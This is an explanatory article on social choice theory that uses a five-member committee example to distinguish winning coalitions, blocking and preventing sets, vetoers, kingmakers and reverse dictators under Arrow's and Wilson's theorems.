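# Deciding coalitions, preventing sets and vetoers in voting

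## What does it mean for a group of voters to decide an outcome?

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a common decision. Part of the subject concerns power, meaning which sets of voters can bring about an outcome under a given voting rule and which can only stop one. Theorists call any set of voters a coalition, whether or not its members have made an agreement. They have several terms for coalitions with power (decisive, winning, blocking, preventing), which are easy to confuse because in ordinary speech all such groups "decide".

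Suppose a committee has five members, numbered 1 to 5, and a proposal passes if and only if 1, 2 and at least one of 3, 4 and 5 support it. Members 1 and 2 have a good claim to decide the outcome, since nothing passes without both of them, but a proposal fails if they are its only supporters. Members 3, 4 and 5 look weak, since a proposal needs the support of only one of them, but it fails if all three withhold their support. Members 1, 2 and 3 together can pass any proposal, although 4 or 5 could take the place of 3.

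Five people can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. Seven of these can pass a proposal:

- with three members: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}
- with four members: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}
- with all five: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

A list of this kind is a simple game, and the coalitions on it are the winning coalitions. In *The topology of simple games*, Valentiner and Volić (2025) require only that adding members to a winning coalition keeps it winning, so the three smallest coalitions determine the other four. Weighted votes produce the same list if members 1 and 2 have three votes each, the others have one each, and seven of the nine votes are needed to win. Members 1 and 2 together then have six votes, one fewer than they need. The United Nations Security Council works in a similar way. Each of its five permanent members can stop a resolution, but a resolution needs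 nine votes, so the five cannot adopt one by themselves.

### Rankings and rules

A vote on a single proposal is a choice between two options, the proposal and the status quo. With three or more options, a yes or no doesn't give enough information, so the theory starts from rankings. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, and a profile is the list of these rankings, one for each voter. We write x Pᵢ y when voter i prefers x to y, and x Rᵢ y when voter i ranks x at least as high as y. Without the subscript, P and R describe how the group compares the options, so x P y means that the group ranks x above y.

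Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of rule that take a profile as input. A social choice rule turns the profile into a chosen option, or a set of options if there are ties. A social preference rule turns it into a group comparison of every pair of options. One can often convert one kind into the other. To get a choice from a group ranking, one takes whatever is at the top. To get a ranking from a social choice rule, one applies the rule repeatedly, removing the winners each time, and ranks the options in order of removal. But keeping y from being chosen is different from getting x ranked above y, and a coalition may be able to do only one of these.

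A simple game defines a social preference rule in which the group ranks x above y when the voters who prefer x to y form a winning coalition. Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, traces this use of simple games to a 1952 paper by the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who called the winning coalitions "generalized majorities". Ordinary majority rule is the special case in which the winning coalitions are those with more than half the voters. In *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), x beats y if some winning coalition unanimously prefers x to y. This is equivalent, because adding voters to a winning coalition never makes it a losing one. If neither x nor y beats the other, the group ranks them equally.

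Some lists of winning coalitions give contradictory results because they include two coalitions with no members in common. In an example from Valentiner and Volić, there are four voters, and a coalition wins whenever it contains at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two. The first and third voters then form a winning coalition, and so do the second and fourth. If the first and third prefer x to y while the second and fourth prefer y to x, the group would rank both x above y and y above x. The five-member committee doesn't have this problem, because members 1 and 2 belong to all of its winning coalitions, so any two of them overlap.

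### When group preferences go in circles

A voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Groups are less reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic case in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it. Three voters, here U, V and W, rank three options:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | A | B | C |
| V | B | C | A |
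| W | C | A | B |

Suppose voters U and W prefer A to B, U and V prefer B to C, and V and W prefer C to A. Majority rule then ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. In such a cycle, whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. If all rankings are equally likely, cycles occur in 5.6% of cases with three voters and three options, according to figures that Monjardet takes from Guilbaud, and the share rises towards 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Cycles become much more common with more options, appearing about 96% of the time with 25 voters and nine options.

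How much consistency should one ask of a group, then? Theorists work with three standards, each weaker than the one before.

Group preference is *transitive* if x R y and y R z always imply x R z, where x R y means that the group ranks x at least as high as y. This applies to ties as well as strict rankings, so if the group ranks x above y and y level with z, it must rank x above z.

A group preference is *quasi-transitive* if its strict part P is transitive, so that x P y and y P z imply x P z, while ties need not carry over. For example, a group of two voters might rank one option above another only when both voters do, and otherwise treat the two options as tied. One voter ranks the options y, x, z from best to worst, and the other ranks them x, z, y. Both prefer x to z, so the group ranks x above z. They disagree about y and x, and about y and z, so the group treats y as tied with each.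 The group preference is quasi-transitive but not transitive, since x and z are both tied with y but not with each other.

A group ranking is *acyclic* if no chain of strict rankings leads back to where it started. Suppose that in the five-member committee, members 1 and 2 rank the options x, y, z from best to worst; member 3 ranks them z, x, y; member 4 ranks them y, z, x; and member 5 ranks them z, y, x. Members 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to y, so the committee ranks x above y. Members 1, 2 and 4 prefer y to z, so it ranks y above z. But only members 1 and 2 prefer x to z, and the committee ranks those two options level. Its ranking is therefore acyclic but not quasi-transitive. Acyclicity is enough for choosing from a finite set because it guarantees at least one option with nothing ranked above it, which in this example is x.

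### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet and many after him studied particular voting rules. There are a great many to study: by a formula in Grossi, even three voters and two options allow 6,561 social choice rules, most of them absurd. The economist Kenneth Arrow went about it the other way round in 1951. He wrote down properties that a social preference rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia follows, four of the conditions on a rule f are these, where R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is the group comparison that f derives from the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ):

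1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever the voters happen to prefer. In symbols, the domain of f contains every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings of the options. For three voters and three options, with ties allowed, that makes 2,197 profiles.
2. *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group: if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's comparison of x and y depends only on how the voters compare x and y. In symbols, if Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on the pair {x, y} for every voter i, then R and R* agree on {x, y} as well.
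4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter i such that, for every profile and every pair x, y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y.

Arrow also required the group preference to be transitive and to compare every pair of options. He proved that no rule meets all these demands when there are more than two options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) connects this result to the cycle above.

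The Borda count violates independence because voters' opinions about B can change how the group ranks A against C. It gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. In Condorcet's profile, A, B and C get three points each, so A and C tie. If U's ranking changes to B, A, C; V's to C, A, B; and W's to B, C, A, each voter's preference between A and C stays the same. But A now has two points and C has three, so the group ranks C above A. Majority rule satisfies independence because it compares A and C by counting only how many voters prefer each to the other.

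### Decisive coalitions, dictators and vetoers

A coalition is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the whole group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members prefer x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the notion to Arrow. For a rule based on a simple game, the decisive coalitions are exactly the winning ones, so the committee has seven decisive coalitions. Weak Pareto is the condition that the coalition of all voters is decisive.

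A dictator is a voter who is decisive alone. A vetoer can stop the group from ranking y above x by preferring x to y. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) treats both vetoers and dictators as something a good voting rule should avoid. In a simple game, the vetoers are the voters who belong to every winning coalition, so their support is necessary for winning. A dictator's support is both necessary and sufficient. Every dictator is a vetoer, but as *Computability of simple games* (2011) points out, a vetoer need not be a dictator. In the committee, the vetoers are members 1 and 2. Member 1 can stop the committee from ranking y above x, but needs member 2 and at least one other member to get x ranked above y.

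These definitions concern whether a voter's preferences match the group's, which is not quite the same as whether the voter has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts the ranking of whoever sits nearest. He joins a committee of three that votes by majority. Since another member always agrees with him, he is always on the winning side, and he satisfies the definition of a dictator even though he only copies other people's preferences. The example depends on limiting which profiles can occur. Under unrestricted domain, a dictator must also prevail in the profiles where everyone else is opposed, and Zelig always has someone on his side.

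### "Deciding sets"

Not all writers use these terms. Walter Eaves, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, turned to voting theory for a way to set up authorities that would give people joint control over access to databases of personal records. Eaves's dissertation, *Trust-brokerage systems for the Internet* (2001), uses "deciding set" for a group of voters whose support a proposal needs to win. Eaves wrote that such groups can be decisive "without actually imposing their preferences", and that they act as a dictator or, more typically, as a vetoer. Eaves also equated them with the "preventing set" in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games* (Batteau, Blin and Monjardet, 1981).

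This claim is partly right, but it mixes several kinds of power that have to be separated before we can ask whether it is true. In the five-member committee, the support of 1 and 2 is necessary for a proposal to pass, but it is not sufficient, so the two of them are not decisive. The coalition {1, 2, 3} is decisive because its support is sufficient, but its united support is not necessary, since 4 can replace 3. A dictator's support is both necessary and sufficient. No coalition in this committee has both properties, not even all five members, because 1, 2 and 3 can win without 4 and 5.

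A companion paper, Eaves (2018), in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, blurs the distinction further by equating the deciding set with a "winning set", which is a matter of having enough support. It also states that nobody can know the deciding set until the votes are in. That is true of a different property, being pivotal. A voter is pivotal if their vote changes the result, given how the others have voted. If members 1, 2 and 3 support a proposal and 4 and 5 oppose it, member 3 is pivotal. If member 4 then switches to supporting it, member 3 is no longer pivotal. Member 1 is a vetoer in both cases, which anyone could have worked out from the rules before the vote.

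The 1981 paper deals with procedures that pick a single option from each profile, as shown by the notation in Muller (1982), a comment also titled *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*. A preventing set can block an option by preferring another to it, whereas Arrow's decisive coalitions have power over a group ranking. So whether Eaves's phrase is true depends on which group one has in mind. Members 1 and 2 can determine that a proposal fails without being able to pass one they like better. A decisive coalition in Arrow's sense imposes its ranking of two options on everyone else whenever its members agree on that ranking.

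## How does preventing an outcome differ from deciding it?

To pass a proposal in the five-member committee, a coalition needs member 1, member 2 and at least one other. But member 1 alone can stop a proposal, and so can members 3, 4 and 5 together. A coalition that can do this is called a blocking set, which means that the voters outside it do not form a winning coalition.

The list of winning coalitions is also enough to identify the blocking sets. A coalition S is blocking if and only if it shares at least one member with every winning coalition.

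- Suppose S shares no member with some winning coalition W. Then all of W lies outside S. Adding voters to a winning coalition keeps it winning, so the voters outside S win together, and S is not blocking.
- Suppose S is not blocking. Then the voters outside S form a winning coalition, and S shares no member with it.

A vetoer belongs to every winning coalition, so a vetoer is simply a blocking set with one member.

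In the committee, every coalition that contains member 1 or member 2 is blocking, which accounts for 24 of the 32 coalitions. Among the other eight, only {3, 4, 5} blocks, since any smaller group leaves out someone who can join members 1 and 2 to form a winning coalition. The committee therefore has 25 blocking sets but only 7 winning coalitions. Every winning coalition is also a blocking set, and the other 18 blocking sets can stop a proposal but not pass one. The remaining seven coalitions (the empty one, and members 3, 4 and 5 singly or in pairs) can do neither.

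A coalition blocks exactly when its complement, meaning everyone else, loses. There are therefore as many blocking sets as losing coalitions, so in any simple game with n voters the winning coalitions and the blocking sets together number 2ⁿ. Here, the 7 winning coalitions and 25 blocking sets add up to 2⁵, or 32. A rule change that adds winning coalitions removes the same number of blocking sets. If members 1 and 2 no longer needed a third supporter, {1, 2} would become a winning coalition and {3, 4, 5} would lose its power to block.

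Valentiner and Volić treat the list of blocking sets as a game in its own right, the dual of the original. Taking the dual twice gives back the original game. The committee's smallest blocking sets are {1}, {2} and {3, 4, 5}, and a coalition that shares a member with all three must contain 1, 2 and one of the others, which is the committee's rule for passing a proposal. (Usage varies here. Valentiner and Volić define a blocking coalition as a losing one whose complement also loses. That would leave out {1, 2, 3}, although it does belong to their dual game.)

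Duality also explains how blocking works when a decision has several stages. If a bill needs the approval of two chambers, its opponents have to block it in only one, but if either chamber could enact it alone, they would have to block it in both. The committee works like a legislature with three chambers that must all approve: member 1, member 2, and a panel of members 3, 4 and 5 in which one vote is enough. Opponents can therefore block a proposal if they include member 1, member 2, or all three members of the panel.

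### When the two powers coincide

Winning coalitions and blocking sets are the same coalitions under some rules but not others. Two properties of a simple game settle the matter.

A game is *proper* if the complement of every winning coalition loses, that is, if every winning coalition is a blocking set. A game is *strong* if the complement of every losing coalition wins. Since a blocking set is a coalition whose complement loses, this means that every blocking set wins. Deciding and preventing therefore coincide exactly when a game is both proper and strong.

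*The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) informally describes an improper game as having too many winning coalitions and a game that is not strong as having too few. A game can have both faults. In the earlier four-voter example, a coalition needed one of the first two voters and one of the last two to win. That game is improper because two opposing pairs could both win, and it is not strong because neither side wins if the first two voters oppose the last two.

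Improper games give contradictory results, and some authors who use simple games to model voting have little interest in them, according to a remark quoted in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem in Simple, Regular and Weighted* (2013). But real institutions routinely use games that are not strong, such as any rule that requires unanimity among two or more voters. Valentiner and Volić mention the American jury, which can be described as two different games. If "winning" means securing a conviction, only the full jury wins, and the game is proper but not strong. If "winning" means avoiding a conviction, any single juror wins, and the game is strong but not proper. The second game is the dual of the first, and taking the dual always swaps the two properties.

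Majority rule with an odd number of voters is both proper and strong. With five voters, a coalition wins if it has at least three members. It blocks if at most two voters are outside it, which also requires at least three members. The same 16 of the 32 coalitions therefore win and block. With four voters and three votes required, any two voters can block but cannot win.

*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) lists three names for a game that is both proper and strong: constant-sum, self-dual and decisive. A decisive game is easy to confuse with a decisive coalition, which is a coalition that can get its way. In a decisive game, whenever the voters split into two camps, one of the camps wins.

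Exactly half of all coalitions win in a self-dual game, so counting the winning coalitions is a quick check. One of Valentiner and Volić's examples has six voters. The first two can win together, and either of them can win with any three of the other four. They call the game self-dual because the voters outside each of these coalitions cannot win, but that shows only that the game is proper. Just 26 of its 64 coalitions win, not 32. For example, if the first voter and two of the other four face the second voter and the remaining two, neither side can win.

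Valentiner and Volić call a voter a passer if every coalition containing that voter wins, and point out that anyone who is both a passer and a vetoer is a dictator. In a proper game, a voter who wins alone must also block alone, so every passer is a dictator. Every vetoer is a dictator in a strong game, because there a voter who blocks alone must also win alone. So a rule can have a vetoer who is not a dictator only if it allows stalemates, such as the one the committee reaches whenever members 1 and 2 disagree.

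The same is true when a simple game ranks options. Monjardet shows that, if no voter is indifferent between options, the group ranks exactly one option in each pair above the other if and only if the game is proper and strong. The ranking can still be inconsistent across three or more options. In Condorcet's example, majority rule gives a clear result for every pair, but the results form a cycle.

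### Choosing between two candidates

With only two candidates, games that are both proper and strong have a special place. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that they give exactly the voting rules that are neutral and strategy-proof. A neutral rule treats the candidates alike, so that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Under a strategy-proof rule, no voter can do better by misreporting a preference. (With three or more options, honest voting is much harder to secure.)

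*Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, 2024) describes another way to run these rules. In its example, a university department with seven professors has to hire either Ann or Bob. Professors 1 and 2 are full professors, 3 and 4 are associates, and 5, 6 and 7 are assistants. Each full professor's vote is worth 4 points, each associate's 2 and each assistant's 1, and a candidate needs 8 of the 15 points.

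The department could poll everyone and add up the points. Or it could proceed in steps:

1. Ask professors 1 and 2. If they agree, their candidate has 8 points and wins.
2. If they disagree, each candidate has 4 points. Ask professors 3 and 4. If they agree, their candidate reaches 8.
3. If they also disagree, each candidate has 6 points. Ask professors 5 and 6. If they agree, their candidate reaches 8.
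4. If they disagree too, the score is 7 to 7, and professor 7 decides.

This is a sequential unanimity rule. Such a rule consists of a sequence of groups of voters, S₁, S₂, …, S_K, the last of which has a single member. The winner is the candidate favoured by the first group whose members all agree. A group in the sequence need not be powerful. Professors 3 and 4 have only 4 points between them, so they can neither win nor block without help, but their agreement decides the winner when professors 1 and 2 disagree. The voter in last place has no special power either, since other sequences for the same rule end with professor 4 or professor 2.

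Every sequential unanimity rule corresponds to a proper and strong game. The procedure always produces exactly one winner and treats Ann and Bob alike. So if a coalition supports one candidate and everyone else supports the other, exactly one side wins, and the same side would win if they swapped candidates. Gaining a supporter never hurts a candidate, because the new supporter can make an earlier group unanimous only in that candidate's favour.

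Each of the smallest winning coalitions consists of all the members of one group in the sequence, plus one member of each earlier group. If all these people favour Ann, no earlier group can be unanimous for Bob, so Ann wins. The professors have 15 such coalitions: one from the first group, two from the second, four from the third and eight from the last.

Going from the game to a sequence takes more work. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou's algorithm starts from the smallest winning coalitions and builds the sequence backwards:

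- Choose any voter to go last, and discard every coalition that contains this voter. If the choice is professor 7, eight of the 15 coalitions go.
- Choose a group of at least two voters that forms part of a remaining coalition and shares a member with every coalition discarded so far. If several groups qualify, do not choose one that contains another. Put the chosen group in front of the sequence and discard the coalitions that contain it. Professors 5 and 6 qualify, and four more coalitions go.
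- Repeat until no group qualifies. Professors 3 and 4 come next, and two more coalitions go.
- Put whatever coalitions are left at the front. Here only {1, 2} is left.

The sequence gives the same winner as the game. Suppose every member of one of the original coalitions, C, favours Ann. Some group in the sequence lies inside C, so its members all favour Ann. Every group before it in the sequence shares a member with C. The second step of the algorithm guarantees this for groups the algorithm chose later, and for the leftover coalitions it follows because any two winning coalitions overlap. Each of these groups therefore contains a supporter of Ann and cannot be unanimous for Bob. The first unanimous group in the sequence must then favour Ann, so she wins.

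In the version published in 2026, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou add that the sequence always has fewer groups than there are smallest winning coalitions. So in the worst case, checking the groups in order takes fewer steps than searching through the coalitions one at a time. The professors need at most four steps.

Under all these rules, keeping Bob out is the same as electing Ann, so preventing is not a separate power. The five-member committee is different because a proposal needs a winning coalition to pass, while the status quo stays in place without one.

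### Preventing sets

The term "preventing set" suggests a coalition with only the negative power to stop things. Its formal definition gives it much more. Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, considers a social choice rule f that picks one or more options from every profile. A coalition C is a preventing set for f if, for every profile and every pair of options x and y,

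if x Pᵢ y for every voter i in C, then f does not choose y.

For every pair of options, a preventing set must be able to keep out either one by preferring the other. Suppose the committee has two options, a proposal and the status quo. Member 1 can keep the proposal out by preferring the status quo, but can't keep the status quo out by preferring the proposal, because that takes a winning coalition. So {1} is a blocking set but not a preventing set. The committee's preventing sets are its seven winning coalitions.

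This also holds with more options if the committee chooses each option unless a winning coalition unanimously prefers another to it. (The committee always chooses at least member 1's favourite, because every winning coalition includes member 1.) Suppose the members of a coalition that does not win rank x first and y second, and everyone else ranks y first and x second. Only the coalition's members prefer anything to y, so no winning coalition unanimously does. The committee therefore chooses y, and the coalition has failed to prevent it.

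Packel points out that a preventing set can make x the only option chosen if all its members rank x first. They then prefer x to each of the other options, so the rule cannot choose any of those, and it has to choose something. If the members agree only that x is better than y, they can still keep y out, but the rule may choose a third option instead of x.

Any two preventing sets must also share a member if, as Packel assumes, the rule never chooses y when everyone prefers x to y. If two preventing sets had no members in common, one could rank x first and y second, the other could rank y first and x second, and any remaining voters could rank these two options above all the others. The first set would rule out y, the second would rule out x, and Packel's assumption would rule out every other option, so the rule would have nothing left to choose. Packel applied the same reasoning to larger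 collections of preventing sets to find limits on how many options a rule can handle.

A coalition that can force the choice of a shared favourite may still not be a preventing set. When seven voters use plurality rule, which chooses the option with the most first places, any four can force the choice of an option by all ranking it first. But two of the four might rank the options x, z, y and the other two z, x, y, while the remaining three voters put y first. Then y wins with three first places to two each for x and z, even though all four members of the majority prefer x to y.

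Monjardet and colleagues, whose 1981 paper Eaves cited for the term, define a monotonic procedure by a condition that Muller's comment restates. If the procedure chooses x in one profile, it must not choose y in any other profile where all the voters who preferred x to y still do. So whenever x wins under a monotonic procedure, the voters who prefer x to y can prevent y by preferring x to y. This preventing power covers one pair of options, whereas Packel's definition covers every pair. Monjardet and colleagues show that monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness, which connects preventing sets to honest voting.

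Eaves's description of a deciding set, as a group whose support a proposal needs, fits a blocking set much better than a preventing set. A proposal cannot pass the committee without member 1, but member 1 cannot prevent the status quo, as a preventing set could. Eaves did distinguish the two powers in the paper on collaborative computing, which borrows terms from computer security. A voter who can veto any policy causes "denial of service", while one who can force a policy on others causes "enforced service". A blocking set can cause denial of service, and a preventing set can cause both.

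The confusion may come from Eaves's use of simple majority rule with two options to explain deciding sets. Under that rule, if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains or is indifferent, the winning coalitions, blocking sets and preventing sets are the same.

The table below compares these powers in a proper game such as the committee's.

| | What it can force | What it can stop | In the committee |
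|---|---|---|---|
| Winning coalition | The group ranks x above y, if all members prefer x to y | The group ranking y above x, if all members prefer x to y | Seven coalitions, such as {1, 2, 3} |
| Preventing set | The choice of x alone, if all members rank x first | The choice of y, if all members prefer x to y | The same seven |
| Blocking set | Only the survival of the status quo, unless it is also a winning coalition | The group ranking y above x, if all members prefer x to y | 25 coalitions, such as {1} and {3, 4, 5} |
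| Vetoer | Only the survival of the status quo, unless also a dictator | The group ranking y above x, by preferring x to y | Members 1 and 2 |
| Dictator | The group ranks x above y, whatever the others prefer | Any group ranking that reverses the dictator's preference | None |

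## How can a group settle an outcome without getting what it prefers?

Members 3, 4 and 5 of the committee can together defeat any proposal but cannot pass one. Blocking is only one way a group can influence an outcome without getting what it prefers. In some cases the voting rule alone causes the problem, so one could predict it before anyone votes. In others the problem depends on how people vote, and it disappears if one of them changes their mind.

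### Keeping the status quo

Suppose the committee's status quo is a, and b and c are proposed as replacements. Member 1 ranks the options b, a, c from best to worst, and the other four members rank them c, a, b. The four want to replace a with c, but they need member 1's agreement, and member 1 prefers a to c. Member 1 wants to replace a with b, but nobody else does. So a stays, although it is nobody's first choice.

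The veto is still useful to member 1. Without it, the committee would adopt c, member 1's third and last choice, instead of member 1's second choice. Member 1 could do better than that second choice only if the others were willing to bargain.

Member 1's power to stop c comes from the rule's list of winning coalitions. But an option that nobody puts first survives only because of how the members vote. If members 2 and 3 shared member 1's ranking, the three of them could pass b.

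A group can also block a proposal without agreeing on anything better. Suppose c is a spending plan that members 1 and 2 support. Member 3 wants a cheaper plan, member 4 wants a more expensive one, and member 5 wants no plan at all. If all three prefer the status quo to c, they can defeat c together. A coalition can replace the status quo only if it agrees on a particular replacement, and these three could not agree on one even if they had the votes to pass it.

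### Excluding one option and getting a worse one

A winning coalition can do more than defend the status quo, but its members may still regret the result. Suppose that the committee has no status quo and chooses from the core, meaning the options to which no winning coalition unanimously prefers another. The members rank three options as follows:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
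| 1 and 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 4 and 5 | c | a | b |

- Members 1, 2 and 3 prefer b to c. They form a winning coalition, so c is out.
- Members 1, 2, 4 and 5 prefer a to b. Members 1, 2 and 4 would be enough to win, so b is out.
- Members 1 and 2 prefer a to c, and members 3, 4 and 5 prefer c to a. Neither side is a winning coalition, so this comparison excludes nothing.

That leaves a, member 3's worst option. Member 3 helped cause this, because members 1 and 2 needed a third member to exclude c, and members 4 and 5 ranked c first. If member 3 had ranked c above b, both a and c would have been in the core, so member 3 has a reason to misreport its preferences.

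Member 3's problem is that b has enough support to keep c out of the core but not enough to stay in the core itself. An option can exclude another from the core even when it is no longer in the core itself.

The members of the coalition {1, 2, 3} agree only that b should rank above c, and they got that ranking. Members 1 and 2 put a first, while member 3 puts it last.

The rule lets members 1, 2 and 3 exclude c, but the votes of members 4 and 5 determine who benefits. If those two instead ranked the options c, b, a, only members 1 and 2 would prefer a to b, and b would stay in the core with a.

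### Kingmakers

Some groups settle a vote without having any special power under the rule. For example, two large parties might each hold 45 seats in a 100-seat parliament, with a small party holding the other 10. A majority requires 51 votes. One large party wants a and the other wants b. The small party prefers a to b, but its favourite is c, which is not on the ballot. It votes for a, which wins by 55 to 45. If it had voted for b, b would have won by the same margin.

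People often call a small party a kingmaker when its votes decide between two large ones. If it has 10 seats and the large parties have 90 between them, it is neither a winning coalition nor a blocking set, because it cannot pass a proposal alone or stop one that both large parties support. It is pivotal only when the large parties disagree.

The rule puts all three parties in the same position. Any two have a majority and none has one alone, so 10 seats are as useful as 45. The large party that voted for a was also pivotal, since b would have won by 90 to 10 if that party had switched. The small party attracts attention because people take the large parties' votes for granted and only its vote is in doubt.

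Eaves wrote that a "Kingmaker" group can sometimes emerge and that, according to Arrow's theorems, it has unfair influence. But Arrow's theorem is about dictators, who get their way whatever the other voters prefer, and this parliament has neither a dictator nor a vetoer. Eaves also suggested searching for the alignments of voters that would produce kingmakers, and compared this task to bin packing, a hard problem in computer science. The need for a search suggests that who is a kingmaker, unlike who is a vetoer, depends on the votes.

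The small party also has no control over which options come to a vote. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, distinguishes the content of an agenda (the options on it) from its structure (the order in which voters consider them). Whoever left c off the ballot had power over the content, and the small party could only choose between the remaining options.

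The power to break ties can even hurt a voter. Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, a textbook glossary, describes the "chair's paradox", in which three voters choose among three candidates and the one who can break ties ends up with the candidate they like least. In an example using Condorcet's profile, U is the chair and ranks the candidates A, B, C from best to worst, while V ranks them B, C, A and W ranks them C, A, B. Each votes for one candidate, and if there is a three-way tie, the candidate U voted for wins.

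If V and W vote for the same candidate, that candidate wins; otherwise the chair's candidate wins, so the chair can do no better than vote for A. V and W can work out that A will therefore win unless they both vote for B or both vote for C. W prefers A to B and so won't vote for B, but both V and W prefer C to A, so they vote for C, the chair's least preferred candidate.

### Deciding in reverse

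In principle, a voter could settle everything and always get the opposite of what they want. A *reverse dictator* is a voter i such that, for every profile and every pair of options x and y, x Pᵢ y implies y P x. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, calls such a voter a suppressed individual and "a dictator turned upside down".

No one would design a rule with a reverse dictator, but theorists consider such rules because they are among the few possibilities left after dropping weak Pareto from Arrow's conditions. Weak Pareto ensures both that the voters have some influence and that it works in the right direction. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson replaced weak Pareto with *non-imposition*, which requires only a little influence: for every pair x and y, there is at least one profile in which the group ranks x at least as high as y. This excludes rules that put y above x whatever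 the voters think.

Wilson's theorem covers any finite number of voters and at least three options. If a social preference rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and non-imposition, then it has a dictator, has a reverse dictator, or is *null*, meaning that the group ranks all options as tied in every profile.

Vannucci calls the null rule a "global stalemate". It is all that remains if one also forbids both kinds of dictator.

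Holliday and Kelley (2020) give the steps of a proof in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*. They suppose that the rule is not null and use Arrow's theorem at the end.

1. *The group can rank any option above any other.* Because the rule is not null, some profile gives x P y for some pair x and y. Take a third option z. By non-imposition, some other profile gives y R z. Now construct a profile in which each voter compares x and y as in the first of these profiles, and y and z as in the other. (There is always a ranking of the three options that fits.) By independence, the group again has x P y and y R z, so transitivity gives x P z. Repeating the argument with other options covers every pair in both directions.

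2. *The group either follows all unanimous preferences or reverses them all.* Suppose that when everyone prefers x to y, the group has x R y. By step 1, some profile gives y P z. Move x to the top of every voter's ranking in that profile. The comparison of y and z does not change, so the group has x R y and y P z, and therefore x P z. By independence, the group ranks x above z whenever everyone does. Similar arguments extend this to every pair, which gives weak Pareto. If the group instead has y R x when everyone prefers x to y, start from a profile that gives z P y. Moving x to the top now leads to z P x, and the group reverses every unanimous preference.

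3. *One voter is responsible.* If the group follows unanimous preferences, Arrow's theorem says there is a dictator. If it reverses them, define a new rule that turns every group ranking upside down. The new rule satisfies weak Pareto and keeps the other properties, so it has a dictator. Under the original rule, that voter is a reverse dictator.

Fishburn had used the same inversion to prove a related theorem by Bengt Hansson. Hansson's theorem assumes that, for each pair of options, different profiles can lead to different choices, which excludes the null rule.

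With only two options, a voting rule can reverse unanimous preferences without the result depending on one voter. Suppose three voters choose between x and y, and the option with fewer votes wins. If all three prefer x, then y wins, but no single voter always gets the opposite of what they want. With three or more options, Wilson's other conditions imply that there is such a voter, and the whole reversal comes from them.

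### Murakami's priority and later results

The economist Yasusuke Murakami had already proved much of this in his 1968 book, *Logic and Social Choice*. He assumed the conclusion of step 1, known as strict non-imposition, and showed that the rule must have a dictator or a reverse dictator. He called the absence of a reverse dictator "non-persecution".

In *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* (1994), Malawski and Zhou show that a rule satisfying Wilson's conditions is null, always follows unanimous preferences, or always reverses them. They explain in a note that the *Journal of Economic Theory* had accepted the paper when Bernard Monjardet told them that Murakami's book contained a weak version of their main result. They withdrew the paper and sent it to another journal, hoping to make the result better known.

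Under the other conditions, non-imposition and not being null are together equivalent to Murakami's assumption, as step 1 shows. Holliday and Kelley showed that Malawski and Zhou were therefore wrong to think their version slightly more general than Murakami's, and that other writers were wrong to describe Wilson's theorem as stronger than Murakami's.

The definitions of both kinds of dictator apply only when the dictator prefers one option to another, so an indifferent dictator may leave the decision to others. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, compare this to a chain of command. In their example, a company ranks four options, w, x, y and z, and its chief executive's preferences always prevail. If the chief executive is indifferent between x and y, another executive decides, and if the indifference is between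 z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. However, the chief executive could not leave the three comparisons among x, y and z to three different people, because their answers might form a cycle.

If neither the voters nor the group can rank options as tied, there is no decision to delegate. With n voters, exactly 2n rules then satisfy the conditions, according to *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009). For each voter, one rule copies that voter's ranking and another reverses it.

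Wilson proved a second theorem that also drops the non-imposition condition. The options then fall into tiers, and the group ranks every option in a higher tier above every option in a lower one, whatever the voters prefer. Within a tier of three or more options, the rule is null or has a dictator or reverse dictator for that tier. Within a tier of two options, the group can use any rule, including majority voting.

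Different people can have power over different tiers, but nobody controls how options in different tiers rank against each other. Cato and Sekiguchi (2010), in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, compare two ways of dividing six options, which make 15 pairs, among three voters. With tiers of three, two and one, and a different local dictator for each, the voters control three pairs, one pair and none. The other 11 pairs have the same ranking in every profile. With three tiers of two, each voter controls one pair, and the other 12 are fixed. Cato and Sekiguchi proved that, when every tier has a local dictator, a more equal division of this kind always leaves more pairs that nobody controls.

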